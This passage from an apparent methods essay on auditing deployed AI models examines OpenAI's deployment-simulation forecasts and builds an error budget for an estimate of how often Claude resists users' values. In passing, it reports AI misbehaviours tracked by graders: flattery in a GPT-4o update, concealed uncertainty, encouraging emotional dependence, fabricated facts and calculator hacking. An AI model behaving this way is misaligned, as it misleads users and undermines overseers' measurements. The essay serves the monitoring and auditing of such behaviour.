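Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in the six categories were about 37 times larger than in the others, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so the average for the six would have to be at least 37. Yet these are six of the eight misalignment categories, for which they report an average error of only 3.6. They call the 37-fold figure a comparison of "raw" errors, which may mean that they left out the usual adjustment for very small counts. Without it, a category with almost no cases in WildChat could have a very large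 ratio. The six categories also did significantly worse on a score that allows for chance in small counts, so the estimates for them are less accurate, though by how much is uncertain.

Outsiders also generally can't see a model's raw reasoning, because companies don't usually publish it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. For the three models in the paper by Williams and colleagues, it rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. Despite these small average increases, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

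Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. But there were no real traffic figures for the other companies' models, so this agreement doesn't show that either test is accurate. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may largely reflect general quality, and they worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the analysis with o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

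### Errors that the check cannot reveal

Comparing a forecast with later traffic exposes an error only if it affects the two differently. Deployment simulation uses the same graders before and after release, so a grader's mistakes can enter both figures. With a sensitivity of $s$ and a false positive rate of $f$, the measured rate of a rare behaviour is about $sr + f$, where $r$ is the true rate. The ratio of forecast to outcome becomes

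$$\frac{s\,r_{\text{forecast}} + f}{s\,r_{\text{real}} + f}$$

If the grader misses half of the cases but never flags a reply wrongly, $f$ is zero and $s$ cancels, so the forecast can look perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rate. False flags make a bad forecast look better. Suppose the behaviour's true rate is 1 per 100,000 replies in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 in real traffic, and the grader wrongly flags another 20 per 100,000 in each. The measured rates are then 21 and 30, so the forecast appears to be off by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10.

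OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but in the GPT-5.6 card it cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and that the judge for fabricated facts has relatively low precision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations may also have led the grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none. If the grader labels a correct name as invented because the software removed it from the user's message, it can make the same mistake in simulated and real conversations. People would need to read only about a hundred flagged replies from each category, or 2,000 at most, to estimate roughly what share of the flags in each are false.

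Both sides of the comparison also cover the same filtered subset of ChatGPT traffic, which excludes business customers and people who withhold their data. Even if a forecast matched that subset exactly, the comparison would not reveal whether it was wrong about the excluded users.

### From misbehaviour to warmth and candour

OpenAI says that deployment simulation could be applied to any property of a deployed model, and the procedure allows value labels to be used in place of the misbehaviour graders. But the published checks cover only 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which do not include flattery, the main fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

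The tracked category closest to warmth is emotional reliance, meaning that the model encourages harmful dependency or exclusivity in the user's relationship with it. Concealing uncertainty is close to a lack of candour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that emotional reliance would become slightly less common than with GPT-5.2, but it became 2.5 times as common. The simulation also predicted a 39 percent rise in concealed uncertainty, but the rate hardly changed. Two categories for one model are weak evidence, and a reply can be warm without encouraging dependency. Still, these results give no reason to expect warmth and candour to be especially easy to forecast.

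Values are easier to forecast than misbehaviour in two respects. Many values are common, so a simulation of 100,000 independent conversations would measure one as common as helpfulness, at 23.4 percent, to within about 0.3 percentage points. Misbehaviour is rarer, and some of the small changes in it were little more than noise. Self-harm violations, for example, went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Warmth also depends less than calculator hacking on whether the simulated tools work properly.

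Audits of values need much greater accuracy, however. An error by a factor of 1.5 may be tolerable for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, but for a value at 23.4 percent it would allow anything from about 16 to 35 percent. Helpfulness differed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a factor of only 1.08, and strong resistance by 1.4. Both differences are smaller than the 1.5-fold change at which the simulation became good at predicting the direction of change.

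Simulated conversations may also misrepresent a new model's tone, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies and the new one may continue in the same style. If the old model was warm, the new model could seem warmer in the simulation than in its own conversations. An auditor could check for this by comparing simulated first replies, which have no earlier replies to imitate, with later ones.

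Forecasting the difference between two models may be more realistic than forecasting either model's exact rate. OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same GPT-5.5 conversations and reported the change between the two simulations. If the environment makes both models seem 30 percent too warm, the ratio between them is still correct. The errors don't fully cancel if the environment or the labelling model treats the two models differently, as AI judges sometimes do.

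Anthropic could test this on its own models. Before a release, it could have the new model reply to a sample of its predecessor's conversations, label the 339 values in the replies, and register a forecast for each of its four axes. A few weeks later, it could label real conversations with the new model and check whether the forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. Human readers would also have to label some conversations from both sets, to catch any errors that the forecast and the later count share.

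## What does a full error budget look like for one claim?

An error budget lists the sources of error in an estimate and how much each could change it. A good claim to test is Huang and colleagues' 2025 estimate that Claude strongly resists users' values in 3.0 percent of conversations.

The rate of strong resistance depends on which conversations are counted. It is 3.0 percent of subjective conversations and 4.7 percent of those in which the labelling model found a user value. It would be about 1.3 percent of the original sample if Claude never strongly resisted anyone in the discarded conversations. The target population for this budget is all subjective conversations with Claude, on any plan or product.

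### The budget

Each row of the table starts from 3.0 percent and changes one thing. "Measured" means the result follows from published figures, and "assumed" means at least one input is an illustrative value.

| Source of error | What changes | Resulting rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Count mild resistance as well | 5.4% | Measured |
| Specification | Count only conversations with a user value | 4.7% | Measured |
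| Specification | Include the discarded conversations | 1.3% | Measured share, assumed rate of zero |
| Coverage | Logs hold 60% of the target, and the rate in the rest is 0% to 10% | 1.8% to 5.8% | Assumed |
| Coverage of time | The target is a year, and weekly rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 points | 2.6% to 3.4% | Assumed |
| Nonresponse | Users deleted 5% of conversations, with a rate of 9% | 3.3% | Assumed |
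| Sampling | Conversations are independent | 2.94% to 3.06% | Measured |
| Sampling | Conversations cluster by user, with a design effect of 1.6 | 2.92% to 3.08% | Assumed |
| Measurement | Sensitivity is 90% and specificity 99% | 2.2% | Assumed |
| Processing | Half of the filter's errors are factual chats kept by mistake, with no resistance | 3.1% | Measured error rate, assumed split |
| Adjustment | None, because a plain random sample needs no weights | 3.0% | Not applicable |

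The fully measured rows concern either the definition of resistance or chance. Chance has only a slightly larger effect than rounding, which lets a published 3.0 percent stand for anything from 2.95 to 3.05. The errors that could make the claim badly wrong are in coverage and in the labels, and nobody has measured them.

Huang and colleagues compared creative writing and software development in three samples of conversations, and the rate of strong resistance ranged from zero to 10.5 percent. The assumed range of 0 to 10 percent for the missing traffic is therefore plausible, although a product that attracts many forbidden requests could exceed it. The assumed weekly variation is also plausible. If creative writing gained 2 percentage points of traffic at the expense of software, the overall rate would rise by about 0.17 points. The 60 percent is only illustrative, because Anthropic has not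 published the share of Claude's conversations that takes place on the Free and Pro plans.

The specificity of 99 percent has the weakest support. Reviewers judged the label for Claude's response correct in 72 of 80 conversations, but Huang and colleagues don't say which labels were wrong in the other eight. At a rate of 3.0 percent, we would expect only two or three cases of strong resistance among the 80, too few to estimate sensitivity. Even if the labelling model raised no false alarms in the remaining 78 or so, its false alarm rate could be as high as 3.8 percent. The published rate of 3.0 percent already gives a tighter limit, because a false alarm rate much above that would by itself have caused more than 3.0 percent of conversations to be labelled as strong resistance.

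### Why the entries do not add up

Adding the changes in the table would give the wrong answer, partly because some errors affect only part of the target. The label correction lowers the rate by 0.75 points, and missing traffic with no resistance lowers it by 1.2, which would seem to leave 1.05 percent. But the labelling model only read the logged conversations, so its mistakes affect only 60 percent of the target. The correct calculation fixes the labels first and then adds the missing traffic:

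$$P = c \times \frac{a + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} + (1-c)\, r_{\text{missing}}$$

Here $a$ is the published rate, $c$ is the share of the target that the logs cover, and $r_{\text{missing}}$ is the true rate in the rest. With the values in the table, the result is 0.6 × 2.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.35 percent. If the rate in the missing traffic is 10 percent instead, the overall rate is 5.35 percent.

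To combine independent random errors, an auditor adds their squares and takes the square root. If the choice of week adds 0.4 points either way and clustered sampling adds 0.08, the total is 0.41 points, barely more than the error from the choice of week alone. The rows on specification don't belong in any sum, because they change the question the audit answers.

Biases can also cancel each other out. If Claude strongly resists users in 4.1 percent of the missing conversations, the overall rate is 3.0 percent, the same as the published figure, because false positives raise that figure by as much as leaving out the missing conversations lowers it.

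Biases compound when they are in the same direction. If the labelling model missed a quarter of the real cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate in the logs would be 4.0 percent. If the rate in the missing traffic were also 10 percent, the overall rate would be 6.4 percent, more than twice the published rate.

### Presenting the result as a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the result under different assumptions to show which ones matter. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), recommends a similar stress test for AI labelling. The test varies the prompts, decision rules and models to check whether the substantive conclusions hold.

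For the claim about resistance, the two most important unknowns are the labelling model's specificity and the resistance rate in the missing traffic. The table gives the overall resistance rate for combinations of the two, with coverage fixed at 60 percent and sensitivity at 90 percent.

| Rate in the missing traffic | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
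| 1% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 3% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

Every figure in the table is below 10 percent, so the claim that Claude strongly resists users in fewer than one in ten subjective conversations is fairly safe. The claim that it does so in fewer than one in twenty fails only in the bottom row. With a specificity of 99 percent, that claim fails once the rate in the missing traffic exceeds about 9.1 percent. The claim of "about 3 percent" is much less safe, since the figures range from less than a quarter of that to twice as much.

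The table varies only two assumptions, but the fixed ones also affect the figures. Lowering sensitivity from 90 to 70 percent, for example, would add about 0.4 points to each figure in the middle column.

### Which spending would narrow the range most?

The figures in the sensitivity table run from 0.7 to 6.0 percent. An auditor with a limited budget could try to narrow that range by labelling more of the logs, paying people to check labels, or getting access to traffic from another product tier.

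The next table compares these options. It assumes that the new tier represents all the missing traffic and that the labelling model flags 3 percent of the tier's conversations. It also assumes that about two thirds of the flags are correct in both places, as they would be with a specificity of 99 percent. Sensitivity stays at 90 percent.

| Extra work | Range for the overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% to 6.0% |
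| Label another 300,000 logged conversations | 0.7% to 6.0% |
| Have people read 400 flagged conversations from the logs | 1.3% to 5.4% |
| Label 10,000 conversations from the missing tier | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| Do both of the last two, and read the 300 or so flagged conversations from the new tier | 2.0% to 2.5% |

Doubling the sample would cost about $150 at the price Tamkin and colleagues reported for Anthropic's tool, but it would barely narrow the range. Labelling 10,000 conversations from the missing tier would cost about $5 and remove just over half of the range. Getting access to that tier is therefore the best single improvement, although the hard part is the contracts and privacy reviews.

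Human reading helps most once the auditor has that access, because false alarms then account for most of the remaining uncertainty. Reading 700 conversations at five minutes each would take about 58 hours. The readers should concentrate on flagged conversations, because a random sample of 700 would include only about 20 that the model had flagged, and they would spend most of their time on conversations with no resistance.

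Reviewers can't tell from flagged conversations how many cases the model missed, so sensitivity would remain an assumption. Many of the missed cases are probably among the 2.4 percent of conversations that the model labelled "mild resistance", since Huang and colleagues' reviewers found degrees of resistance hard to tell apart. Reading a few hundred of these conversations would be a quick way to look for missed cases.

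These rankings depend on the assumptions, so it makes sense to run a small pilot before spending much. Messing recommends this for AI judges and shows that the best way to reduce error differs between benchmarks. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each nearly halves the error but costs nine times as much. A full design with five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the one-judge, one-wording design and reduce the error by only a further 5 percent. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance, so the first priority was to add questions.

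### What should an audit publish?

Readers can build a budget like this only if the auditor publishes the inputs. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), revised in June, has rules for disclosing them in survey research. It reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people, so an audit of Claude's replies is not a survey under the code. The rules for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as news articles or social media posts, fit such an audit much better.

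Under those rules, researchers must disclose the unit of analysis, the source and dates of the content, the criteria for including it, and the coding scheme. They must also report how many people coded the material, whether they tested agreement between coders, and whether and how they weighted the data. If AI did any of the coding, they must name the system and explain how people validated its output. For random samples, they must describe any part of the target population that the design leaves out. For surveys based on random samples, they must also state whether the margin of error allows for clustering.

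Rothschild and colleagues add a second tier of disclosures for studies that others should be able to reproduce. These include the model's exact version, the prompts, settings such as temperature, and any known biases. They note that even a minor version update can change a model's output, and that good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on rare categories. Strong resistance is a rare category, so a log audit should also publish sensitivity and specificity for each label behind a headline figure. It should report the number of distinct users and the approximate share of the model's traffic that the logs cover as well.

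The next table applies this list to Anthropic's two values studies. Neither had to follow AAPOR's rules, and the first came out before the rules were revised. The last column covers only the 2026 study's main text and what The Decoder reported, not the study's appendix, which contains its prompts, method details and limitations.

| What to publish | *Values in the Wild* (2025) | July 2026 study |
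|---|---|---|
| Unit and source | Conversations, Free and Pro plans | Conversations, Claude.ai, three models, 20 languages |
| Dates | 18 to 25 February 2025 | Two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder |
| Share removed by the subjectivity filter | 56% | Not in the main text |
| Coding scheme and prompts | Printed in full | In the appendix |
| Labelling model | Exact versions | "Claude" in the main text, Sonnet 4.6 according to The Decoder |
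| Human checks | Six reviewers, no test of agreement | Manual review, according to The Decoder |
| Weights or controls | No weights mentioned | Equal groups, with controls for task, topic and user values |
| Margins of error for the main results | No | Not in the main text |
| Number of distinct users | No | Not in the main text |
| Error rates for each headline label | Overall accuracy only | Not in the main text |
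| Share of Claude's traffic covered | No | Not in the main text |

Huang and colleagues do well on most items that describe what they did. They also say they did not test whether reviewers agreed, which is the kind of statement AAPOR asks for. Most of the gaps are in the last four rows, which include several inputs the budget had to assume.

Basic facts are harder to find in Anthropic's 2026 study. The main text clearly describes the equal groups and controls, but it omits the dates and the identity of the labelling model. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* web page gives mixed guidance on this. Its revised rules ask researchers to try to spare readers from following several links, while an older answer on the page, from 2021, accepts a methodological appendix. An appendix is a sensible place for hundreds of value definitions, but the dates and the labelling model would take only one sentence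 in the main text, and they affect how a reader should interpret every result.

Privacy doesn't justify most of the gaps. AAPOR expects researchers to share de-identified data on request or explain why they can't. Privacy is clearly a good reason not to share chats, but a count of users or an error rate doesn't identify anyone. If the share of traffic from business customers is commercially sensitive, Anthropic could publish a broad range, such as 50 to 70 percent.

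### Does a budget built on assumptions give false precision?

A sceptic could object that the range of 1.3 to 5.3 percent may look like a finding but is arithmetic on invented numbers, because nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the logs cover 60 percent of the target. AAPOR's code gives this objection some support. It limits researchers to claiming the precision that their sampling frame and methods justify. For surveys without random selection, it allows a measure of precision only if researchers describe the underlying model in detail and explain how they validated its assumptions. An audit of all Claude use resembles such a survey, because business conversations had no chance of entering the sample.

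However, applying the published figure to all of Claude's conversations requires even stronger assumptions. A reader who takes 3.0 percent, plus or minus 0.06 points, as the rate for Claude in general assumes that the labels are perfect, or wrong in ways that cancel out, and that Claude resists users equally often in unsampled traffic. An error budget uses explicit assumptions instead, which a critic can change. For example, someone who thinks the logs cover 80 percent of the target can put that into the formula and get 1.8 to 3.8 percent.

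The objection is right about some ways of presenting the result. The range of 1.3 to 5.3 percent is not a confidence interval, and no one can say that it has a 95 percent chance of containing the truth. Reporting its midpoint, 3.3 percent, would be worse. That number would seem to confirm the published figure, but it depends on choosing 10 percent as the highest plausible rate in the missing traffic. With a maximum of 20 percent, the midpoint would be 5.3 percent.

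Auditors could also choose their assumptions to reach the conclusion they want. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues, who found that in studies using AI labels, deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 percent of statistically significant effects. An auditor can guard against this by registering a range for each assumption before seeing the results and giving the evidence for it.

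If the auditor cannot defend any range for the missing traffic, they should narrow the claim. A claim about subjective conversations on the Free and Pro plans in one week of February 2025 needs no assumption about business customers. If sensitivity is 90 percent and specificity is between 98 and 100 percent, the rate for that week is between 1.1 and 3.3 percent. Reading a few hundred flagged conversations would narrow that range.
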